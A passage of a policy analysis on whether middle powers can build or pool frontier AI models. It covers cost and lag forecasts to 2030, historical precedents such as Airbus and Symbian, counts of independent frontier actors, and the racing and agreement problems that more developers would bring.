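The national model also has to be better than whatever the government could download, and the Korean contest's results suggest that few will be. For most countries, a sensible reserve would be stored copies of several open-weight models, servers to run them on, and a team that can adapt them. Defence ministries that distrust Chinese weights could use Amazon's Ergo, though the lag would be longer. Training from scratch is worth the extra cost mainly where a country needs to know exactly what went into the model.

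### Pooling with other countries

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why it makes economic sense for countries to train models jointly. Training a model is like writing a book, because the cost is large but stays the same however many people use the result. Running the model is like printing copies, and each country can do that at home. Partners could therefore split the cost of training and still control how they use the model.

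Under the lag formula and rates from the comparison of AI with operating systems, each doubling of a budget shortens the lag by about three months. Four equal partners that pooled their budgets would therefore lag six months less than any one of them alone. If their joint budget then stayed the same, rising training costs would cancel the gain in about thirteen months.

Proposals differ in how much the partners would share:

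- Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, propose a Public AI Company that would train frontier models and sell them under one brand, while a national body in each country adapted and ran them. They would begin with two laboratories, ten people and about $150,000 of computing time, using existing open models.
- Brookings suggests pooling large training runs, computing, testing and some data, and concentrating on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories. Buyers there care who controls the system, so a Chinese supplier's lower price matters less. Europe, Japan and South Korea would promise to buy from one another.
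- García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, want only enough shared computing to keep critical services running in a cut-off. They accept that the partners would still depend on the superpowers, but think they could then negotiate their way back in.

The OECD.AI article adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count overstates the available talent because it includes a French scientist who has worked in California for ten years.

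The main dispute is over who would join. Brookings would build the first joint project around Japan's Noetra, with South Korea as a second anchor. Leicht doubts that either country would reliably join a frontier project, because both depend on American security guarantees. He considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely members, though even they might accept an American offer to leave.

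A draft State Department letter supports Leicht's worry. Brookings describes it from an August Reuters report. The letter was addressed to the 35 signatories of a June American statement on AI, a wider group than the members of Pax Silica, and said that nobody could belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings hopes modest aims will avoid a clash, and a joint project for railway software would probably annoy Washington less than one meant to match OpenAI.

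Europe already has several joint schemes. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reported that the tender opened on 30 July. It offers up to €10 billion of public money, half of it from the EU, and aims to attract at least €20 billion from companies. Brookings says the public share has shrunk since 2025 and expects the first sites to open around mid-2028. The OECD.AI article had expected five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. In September, 19 EU countries launched a separate industrial AI programme worth over €10 billion (Krempl, 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*).

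The newest project is EFAI, a research laboratory that seven European countries launched in Paris on 2 December. The French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), calls it historic. The governments will provide computing time, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an opening in the second quarter of 2027.

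That is about a five-hundredth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a French news report, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. This equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with Leicht's 3 million. EFAI will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so it is a bet on a different technology. Leicht considers such bets reasonable but unlikely to succeed, since the richest laboratories are also looking for new methods and can test them at larger scale.

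The next day, eight large European groups promised to work on joint AI projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes President Macron as "clearly convinced that we can win this race". No public budget so far is large enough to justify his confidence.

### Airbus and Symbian

Advocates of pooling nearly always cite Airbus, which succeeded. In the late 1960s American companies dominated the airliner market, and Europe's national manufacturers were each too small to compete. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and Spain and Britain joined later. Tan and colleagues attribute its success to government finance, early purchase commitments and a division of labour in which Britain made the wings, Spain the tails and Germany the fuselages, and France did the final assembly.

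Airbus was founded in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Its first airliner, the A300, entered service in 1974 and then went more than a year with hardly any new orders. Governments could wait because an airliner sells for decades, whereas an AI model is already hard to sell when it is a year behind.

Aircraft makers also had a few dozen important customers, many of them state-owned airlines that governments could persuade to buy. Tan and colleagues acknowledge these differences and conclude that governments will have to help mainly by funding computing, talent and models. In their cost comparison, Boeing's 747 cost $10–20 billion in today's money, so Leicht's project would cost at least 25 times as much.

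Airbus never became independent of the United States. The A300 flew with General Electric engines. In 1972 the US government refused General Electric a licence to share engine technology with its French partner Snecma, and relented only after Presidents Nixon and Pompidou discussed it. The resulting engine later powered the A320, Airbus's most successful aircraft. Airbus would therefore fail the permission clause that a rival in AI has to meet, though it plainly gave Europe what it wanted.

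Symbian is a closer comparison to AI because it made software. Nokia, Ericsson and Psion, a British maker of pocket computers, founded it in London in 1998, and Motorola soon joined. They wanted a shared operating system for phones before Microsoft could dominate phones the way it dominated PCs. The plan worked for nearly a decade. Around 2006, Symbian ran on about two-thirds of the smartphones sold worldwide, which is easily enough for the grade of rival.

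But Symbian's owners competed with one another and would not share everything. Nokia, Sony Ericsson and Japanese phones each used a different interface, so an application for one often failed on the others. When the iPhone and Android arrived, Symbian needed a thorough redesign, but its owners had conflicting interests in how to do it. Nokia bought out the other shareholders in 2008 and chose Windows Phone as its main system in 2011.

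The partners in Symbian entered a new market early and lost it when the product changed. A joint AI project would enter late, in a market where the product changes every few months. It would need a single management team that could drop a partner's favourite component. Tan and colleagues also want managers to decide on commercial grounds, and would start with a few laboratories rather than twenty and set no permanent national quotas. Brookings gives Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, as an example of the opposite approach. It had a standards association but little capital, and no single party was responsible for a product.

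### Aligning with one superpower or buying from several suppliers

Most middle powers will get their best AI from abroad whatever else they do. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers should accept this and compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats alignment with one superpower as a serious option. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme. The country used its money, energy and location to bargain for access. An aligned country gets the newest models quickly and avoids the cost of developing them. The research group Forethought suggests that countries host American companies' data centres in return for guaranteed access, and buy shares in those companies.

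Chatham House also describes alignment as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to supply. In June, partner governments briefly lost access to Mythos. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the Italian economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) argues that tying Europe's industry to American laboratories would deepen its dependence. She is right that leaving would become harder each year. But a country with no serious alternative gives up little by aligning, provided that the agreement says what happens if access ends and the country keeps enough engineers to switch to another system.

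Buying from several suppliers makes it easier to move. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three dangers:

- A supplier can raise its prices. Software that works with any model makes it easy to leave.
- Computing can run short, and the supplier may serve its own country first. Contracts with data centres in several places reduce this risk.
- A government can order a cut-off. No contract prevents that, so Leicht wants secure domestic servers for national security and at least one weaker developer in a friendly country, such as Mistral.

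Buying from several American companies does not protect a buyer against the US government. In June it restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Anthropic's models, according to Winter-Levy and his co-authors. A buyer who wants protection also needs a Chinese or European supplier, but Chatham House warns that this mix can make all the suppliers suspicious, especially in defence.

Some countries could threaten to withhold something in return, as the Netherlands could with ASML. Winter-Levy and his co-authors find this kind of leverage valuable in almost every future they consider. *Against Comparative Advantage* adds that it works only for the few countries that can endure the American response.

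Alignment and purchasing both leave a country with ordinary access, which ranks below operation on the four-grade scale. A country that purchases access can reach operation cheaply by also keeping a reserve of open-weight models.

### Four probabilities for the end of 2030

The probabilities below are the author's judgement. An event counts only if it is true on 31 December 2030. Market shares would come from an independent usage survey chosen in advance.

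| Event | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A developer from a single middle power reaches the rival grade | 0.8% | 0.2–3% |
| A coalition of middle powers reaches the rival grade | 0.4% | 0.1–2% |
| At least one middle power's model reaches the own product grade | 55% | 35–75% |
| Most middle powers run a capable open-weight model on domestic servers | 85% | 70–95% |

The last event requires at least ten middle powers to each have a public body that uses a capable model every day, on machines that that body or a domestic company controls. The middle powers here are the 17 G20 states other than the United States and China, plus the United Arab Emirates. A model is capable if it is no more than 18 months behind the frontier.

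The calculation starts from the base rates for operating systems and adjusts them for the ways AI is different. Each adjustment is a factor that multiplies the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, a 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.25, and a factor of 2 raises the odds to 0.5, which is a 33 per cent chance. Multiplying odds instead of probabilities keeps the result from exceeding 100 per cent, however many factors apply.

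| | Single developer, rival | Coalition, rival | Single developer, own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Starting odds | 0.030 | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| No applications barrier | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Followers can learn from leaders | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Costs that rise several-fold a year | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | × 0.4 |
| Imported chips | × 0.1 | × 0.25 | × 0.8 |
| Time left before 2031 | × 0.7 | × 0.15 | × 0.7 |
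| Final odds | 0.0013 | 0.0039 | 0.116 |
| Chance for one attempt | 0.13% | 0.4% | 10% |

The base rates for a single developer are Jeffreys estimates from the sixteen cases, with 0 successes in 16 for a rival and 2 in 16 for a product of its own. None of the sixteen was a joint venture between companies from several countries, so the coalition's rate adds Symbian, which succeeded, and Asianux, which did not. That makes 1 success in 18, for which the same method gives a base rate of 8 per cent.

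The factors are rough, and readers who disagree can substitute their own and multiply again. Rising costs hurt a would-be rival most because it has to stay within six months of the leaders. A coalition has more money, and a country building its own product can succeed while further behind. Chips have the largest effect. A rival must be able to train its next model without foreign permission, and four years is too short for one country to build its own supply of advanced chips. A coalition could bargain with its machines and memory chips, while a country building its own product can use Nvidia's chips. The coalition gets the lowest factor for time because no coalition has yet committed enough money.

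France, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates can each reasonably claim to be making a serious attempt. If each has a 0.13 per cent chance of building a rival, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.8 per cent. Without the chip factor it would be about 7 per cent, which is roughly the chance that one of them gets close to the frontier using American hardware. A coalition's single attempt has about three times the chance of one country's, so the six separate attempts together have about twice the coalition's chance.

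For the strategy of building their own product, Russia and South Korea get an extra factor of 2.5 on their odds. This raises each country's chance to 22 per cent, while the other four stay at 10. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia, so Russian assistants face less competition, though it is doubtful whether their models would count as trained from scratch. South Korea is about to launch its free national chatbot. France does not get the extra factor despite having Mistral, because Mistral's assistant had less than 4 per cent of the French market, according to June 2025 figures cited by Tan and colleagues.

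The chance that all six fail is then 0.78² × 0.90⁴, or about 39 per cent, which leaves a 61 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But a much better free assistant from OpenAI would hurt all six at once, which makes them more likely to fail together. The estimate is therefore lower, at 55 per cent.

The forecast for the fourth event starts from odds of 1, because 50 per cent of middle powers' operating systems are still in use. Free weights and the lack of an applications barrier together multiply the odds by 3, the falling cost of running a model by 2, and the need to import hardware by 0.8. That gives odds of 4.8, or 83 per cent, for a typical country. If 18 countries each had that chance independently, ten or more would almost certainly succeed. The main risk is that developers stop publishing good weights or governments forbid it, which would affect all the countries at once. The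 author puts that risk at 15 per cent, so the estimate is 85 per cent.

The ranges for the two rival events come mostly from dividing and multiplying the odds by four, since small errors in five factors add up. The coalition's upper limit also allows for a higher base rate. If Airbus, Galileo and Symbian count as successes and Asianux, Gaia-X, Concorde and Quaero, an abandoned Franco-German search engine, as failures, the base rate for joint projects is 44 per cent. Starting from that rate and leaving out the factor for applications, which those projects mostly did not face, gives the coalition a 1.7 per cent chance. For an own product, halving or doubling each country's odds gives 39 or 83 per cent before the reduction for linked attempts. The range for open-weight models comes from setting the shared danger between 5 and 30 per cent.

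### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his co-authors at Carnegie describe four scenarios based on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of open-source and other cheap ones. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies hold models that nobody can copy, and the US government restricts who may use them. In Tiered Access, the gap is also large, but progress is slower. Good cheap models are available in the other two scenarios, with fast progress in Transform or Die and slow progress in Adopt for Advantage.

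| Event by the end of 2030 | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Single developer, rival | 2% | 0.7% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Coalition, rival | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| At least one own product | 60% | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Most run open-weight models | 95% | 90% | 80% | 75% |

The weights are also the author's judgement. Fast progress gets 70 per cent because the pace has increased since 2024, and small gaps get 60 per cent because the best open-weight model is only about three months behind on general tests. The weighted average of each row is within a percentage point of the estimate above.

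Countries need their own frontier model most in Chokepoint World, but a single developer is least likely to build one there. Leading companies would block distillation and guard their methods, and the US government would have a stronger motive to limit chip exports. A coalition has a slightly better chance in Chokepoint World than in Transform or Die, because governments might be willing to spend after a prolonged cut-off. Its chance is best under Tiered Access, where governments have both a reason to build a model and time to do it.

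National products do well under Tiered Access for a similar reason. Foreigners would lose access to the strongest models, and a slower frontier would make the domestic alternative look less out of date. Transform or Die is bad for national products because anyone could download something better. Governments would still reach the operation grade easily, so a country that expects this scenario should spend its money on servers and staff training.

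### Events that would change the estimates

Several things could happen in the next two years that would justify a different forecast:

- **No national model has a tenth of its home market by 31 December 2028.** An own product needs two years at that level, so its probability would fall to zero. Both rival events would also become impossible, because a rival must first be an own product.
- **A coalition signs binding commitments of $100 billion or more by the end of 2027, with chips on order.** This would multiply the coalition's odds by about five and raise its probability to 2 per cent. EFAI's opening in 2027 would not change the estimate unless its budget grew enormously.
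- **Washington cuts off allies again, for longer than the nineteen days in June.** The coalition's chance would roughly double, and the chance of an own product would rise to about 65 per cent as users looked for something more reliable.
- **Washington requires licences for chip sales to allies.** The chance of an own product would drop to around 40 per cent. Countries that already had servers could go on running open-weight models.
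- **Chinese developers stop releasing their best weights and American ones do not replace them.** The chance that most middle powers run a capable open-weight model would fall to about half, since the copies they had stored would soon be more than 18 months behind.
- **A middle-power developer trains a competitive model on chips that need no American licence.** This would raise the chance of a single-country rival to about 4 per cent.

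## Counting the independent actors at the frontier

Whether one more frontier developer would matter depends partly on how many there are already. In December 2026 the count could be two, three, six or seven, depending on how they are counted. A company chooses what to build, but its government can order it to stop and its suppliers can refuse to sell it chips.

### Companies within six months of the leader

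One rule takes the six-month limit from the rival grade and lists every company whose best public model lags by less than that. On the index that Raschka used, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368 points, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon's Ergo had 323. Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level on 9 June, so Amazon joined the list when it released Ergo on 1 December and will drop off on 9 December unless it releases a better model by then.

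OpenAI and Google clearly qualify. On the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) relaunched in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Meta probably qualifies too, since its Muse Wonder Full had the best score on one of the index's nine tests.

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is a borderline case. According to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6, released in August, scored 61, one point below Fable 5 and just above Kimi K3. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights in the summer, so the frontier reached Kimi K3's level in the spring. Grok 4.6 is within the six-month limit if Fable 5 was the first model to match it, and outside if an earlier model did.

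No middle-power company is on the list. Amazon (2026) compared Mistral Large 4 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which it calls the previous generation. Mistral's model beat both at office automation but trailed both in coding, scientific work and a set of private tasks from Amazon's business. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and was promoting a competitor, but the gaps in scientific work are large.

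The choice of test can also remove companies from the count. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60 per cent of it rests on private questions or answers, and the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. If open models still trail by eight to ten months on private tests, as *How far behind are open models?* estimated, Moonshot and Amazon both drop out, leaving only American companies. The leader also changes with the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

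*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the main contest. China has no company at their level, but it has dozens of capable developers, so the failure of one or two would not remove it from the frontier. But those Chinese developers all answer to the same government.

Counting models instead of companies would overstate the number of independent actors at the frontier. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's AI power partly by how many frontier models it has in each generation, much as analysts compare air forces by generations of fighter jet. In October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index. Counting all five could help a general assess what the United States can use, but only two companies decided to build them.

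### Governments that can stop them

The US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in June, and it has similar power over Google, Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI. Beijing has similar power over Moonshot. Only two governments can therefore order a frontier company to stop, and adding more American or Chinese companies would not change that.

Four more governments could delay the next generation of models by withholding something developers need. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are used to make advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korea makes most of the memory that goes with them, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. Including these governments raises the count to six. They could not stop a developer immediately, because the chips already in its data centres would keep working.

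### Developers who could carry on

Under a third rule, a developer counts as independent if it could still train its next model, and stay within six months of the leader, after losing American chips or Chinese weights. No foreign government can cut the American companies off from American chips, and none of those companies is known to depend on Chinese weights.

Moonshot is harder to judge. Gul reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that within weeks the model reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. So Chinese developers can train without Nvidia. But popularity there partly reflects price, and many Chinese buyers still want American chips. In October *The Epoch Brief* reported trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion worth of them to China through Malaysia. Moonshot would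 probably survive a complete cut-off but fall further behind.

Developers in middle powers mostly pass only half of the test. Mistral, Sarvam and the Korean teams train from scratch and could do without Chinese weights, but all would struggle without American chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, but such projects can still rely on Nvidia's chips.

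| Rule | Who counts in December 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the main contest, by Gul's account | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Companies within six months | Those three, Meta, Amazon, Moonshot; SpaceXAI is borderline | 6 or 7 |
| Governments that can order one of them to stop | United States, China | 2 |
| Governments that could delay their next models | The same two, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan | 6 |
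| Companies within six months that could carry on without American chips and Chinese weights | The American companies; Moonshot is doubtful | 5 to 7 |
| Middle-power developers that meet any of the company rules | None | 0 |

The number of governments matters most to a buyer worried about another cut-off. The second row is more relevant to someone worried about companies racing each other.

### The effective number of actors

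A simple count gives Android, with 74 per cent of the world's phone sales, the same weight as HarmonyOS, with 5 per cent. The effective number of actors takes size into account. It is

1/Σ*s*²

where *s* is each actor's share. The forecaster squares each share, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total. Four actors with a quarter of the market each give exactly 4. If one of them has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the result is 1.06. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament.

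Counterpoint Research puts Android at 60 per cent of phone sales in China in the third quarter of 2026, HarmonyOS at 22 per cent and iOS at 18 per cent. The squares of these shares are 0.36, 0.048 and 0.032, which add up to 0.44, and 1/0.44 is about 2.3.

| Market | Android | iOS | HarmonyOS | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Q3 2024 | 69% | 14% | 17% | 1.9 |
| China, Q3 2026 | 60% | 18% | 22% | 2.3 |
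| China, Q3 2026, with HarmonyOS counted as Android | 82% | 18% | – | 1.4 |
| World, Q3 2026 | 74% | 21% | 5% | 1.7 |
| United States, Q3 2026 | 46% | 54% | – | 2.0 |
| India, Q3 2026 | 92% | 8% | – | 1.2 |

The 2024 figure is generous, because Huawei's phones still ran Android code that summer. Counting them as Android phones lowers it to 1.3. By that count, Huawei's break with Android added almost exactly one effective actor in China in two years, the largest change that any of the sixteen operating-system attempts made to a big phone market after Android.

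The American figure shows a limit of the formula. Phone buyers in the United States choose between two systems with nearly equal market shares, but both come from companies in California. The formula measures how evenly companies divide a market but doesn't account for who can give those companies orders.

The same calculation works for AI computing power if each government counts as one actor. The United States has 72 per cent and China has 10 per cent, so the effective number of actors is between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how the rest is split among other countries. That is close to the figure for phones worldwide. No comparable shares exist for the use of frontier models.

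A newcomer that takes a share *s* proportionally from everyone else changes the sum of squared shares from Σ to (1 − *s*)²Σ + *s*². In the world phone market, a new system with 10 per cent would raise the effective number from 1.7 to 2.0. The 10 per cent required for the own product grade is therefore enough to visibly change a concentrated market.

### How many newcomers to expect

The forecast gave each of six countries a 0.13 per cent chance of producing a frontier rival by the end of 2030, and a coalition a 0.4 per cent chance. The expected number of new frontier actors is the sum:

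6 × 0.0013 + 0.004 ≈ 0.012

The forecast implies about 0.012 expected newcomers over the next four years, or about one if those years were repeated 85 times. Using the ends of its ranges gives between 0.003 and 0.05.

The forecast also depends on the counting rule. If newcomers may depend on American chips, the chip factors drop out and the expected number of new frontier actors rises to about 0.09. If a national model only needs to reach the "own product" grade, the expected number of new national AI products is 0.84, based on two countries with a 22 per cent chance each and four with a 10 per cent chance each.

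These events are not independent. The sum of their chances is still the expected number of newcomers, provided each chance already allows for what the others do, but the chance of two or more newcomers depends on how the events are linked. If the six national attempts were independent, that chance would be about 1 in 40,000. Suppose instead that most of each country's chance comes from one unlikely development, such as a good supply of chips that need no American licence. If that development has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would give each country a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of two or more newcomers is about 1 in 900.

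One actor's success can also make another's less likely. A European coalition would need many of the engineers who now work for Mistral, so a successful joint project would reduce the chance of a successful French one.

American and Chinese companies will probably change the count much more than middle powers will. SpaceXAI returned to the top group in August, and Amazon may stay on the list for only eight days.

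### Fewer cut-offs, less concentrated power

More actors would help buyers only if the new ones answered to different governments. Suppose each government with frontier companies has a 10 per cent chance each year of cutting off foreign users. A country that can buy only from companies under one government has a 10 per cent chance of losing all access in a given year. That chance falls to 1 per cent if it can buy from companies under two governments that act independently, and to 0.1 per cent with three.

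The real gain would be smaller, because the same discovery could alarm several governments at once. Beijing or Paris might react to a report like the one behind the June order much as Washington did.

A second argument concerns power inside countries. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argue that a small group could seize a state if it alone controlled AI that could replace soldiers and officials. Past coups have often failed because soldiers and officials refused to cooperate. Several competing developers would make exclusive control less likely. But a frontier laboratory that answered to an autocrat would give that ruler this kind of AI, so the effect of adding a developer depends on who controls it.

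### More racing

The best-known argument against more actors comes from a model in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only one wins. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

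A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, the teams know nobody's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by *d*. The gain and the loss balance when

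*s* = μ/(*ne*)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams take no risk, three accept a 33 per cent chance of disaster and four accept 50 per cent. These percentages illustrate the formula and are not estimates. Below the maximum, however, going from *n* teams to *n* + 1 always multiplies safety by *n*/(*n* + 1). A fourth team cuts safety by a quarter, while a seventh cuts it by a seventh.

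When teams can see each other's skill, however, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, and teams further back make no difference. This version seems closer to the present, since anyone can look up the leading models' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point in October, so the leaders had little room for caution with or without a Korean or European competitor half a year behind. A newcomer would increase the danger mainly if it became the runner-up or passed the leader.

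Some of the model's assumptions exaggerate the danger. It assumes that one team wins for good, but nobody has yet, and companies have passed each other several times this year. It also assumes that teams can't make agreements and that no government or customer punishes a careless one. Other assumptions may understate the danger. The model gives every team the same enmity, but states could mind losing more than companies do, so adding a national laboratory might raise *e* as well as *n*. Clancy and Naugle expect an arms race once governments judge their own AI by how it compares with an adversary's. They say each side may then attack the other's chips, electricity or data centres, and they cite Iran's use of drones against data centres.

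Pooling has an advantage here because a joint project would add only one team at the frontier, while six separate national projects would add six if they all succeeded.

### Harder agreements

A safety agreement would work only if every government with a frontier developer joined, and each would want to check the others. Two governments form one pair that has to trust each other, three form three pairs, and six form fifteen.

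Nuclear testing is a useful precedent because two middle powers, Britain and France, behaved so differently. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests. France, which had tested its first bomb three years earlier, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. China did so until 1980. The treaty still greatly reduced fallout, so an agreement with holdouts can be worth having. Such an agreement might be worth much less for advanced AI if a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

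Middle powers might also lead an agreement. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict dangerous AI research among its members and use joint economic pressure to deter non-members, including the superpowers, from pursuing it. The pressure would grow as more countries joined.

This strategy conflicts with building a frontier model, because a country that had just spent billions on catching up would have to give up much of what it had bought. Other members might also doubt its promise to stop. The plan's main weakness is that the coalition might not hold together under retaliation. Governments that hesitate even to join a shared research project would need a much bigger scare before they threatened American companies.

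### Influence without a frontier model

Middle powers already influence frontier developers through the supply chain. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think this leverage is most valuable in the scenarios most dangerous for middle powers. It also takes a long time to build. They attribute Taiwan's present position to its semiconductor investments in the early 1980s.

The Dutch government has shown that the leverage works. Since 2019 it has not allowed ASML to send its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have had to use older ones. But it acted under American pressure, and ASML's machines contain American components, so the Netherlands could not easily use the same leverage against the United States.

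Two other cases show the cost of using such leverage:

- In 2019 Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals that chipmakers need. Korean companies kept producing and began to buy from other suppliers, so Japan's threat lost some of its force.
- In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch suspended the measure within two months.

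Market access works faster. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Few companies want to lose 450 million customers, so the European Union has more power of this kind, as its order to Google about Android shows. A small country usually has to accept a product as it is or go without. Even regulators in a large market have to ask for something that costs the company less than leaving or launching late.

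Outside testing requires the developer's cooperation but much less money. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, but its AI Security Institute tests the strongest closed models and learns firsthand about dangerous abilities that most governments can only read about. The institute cannot block a release and depends on companies for access. Public buyers could strengthen its position by refusing to buy models for hospitals, banks or ministries until an approved tester had examined them. A group of middle powers that recognised each other's tests could make that demand together without building a frontier model.
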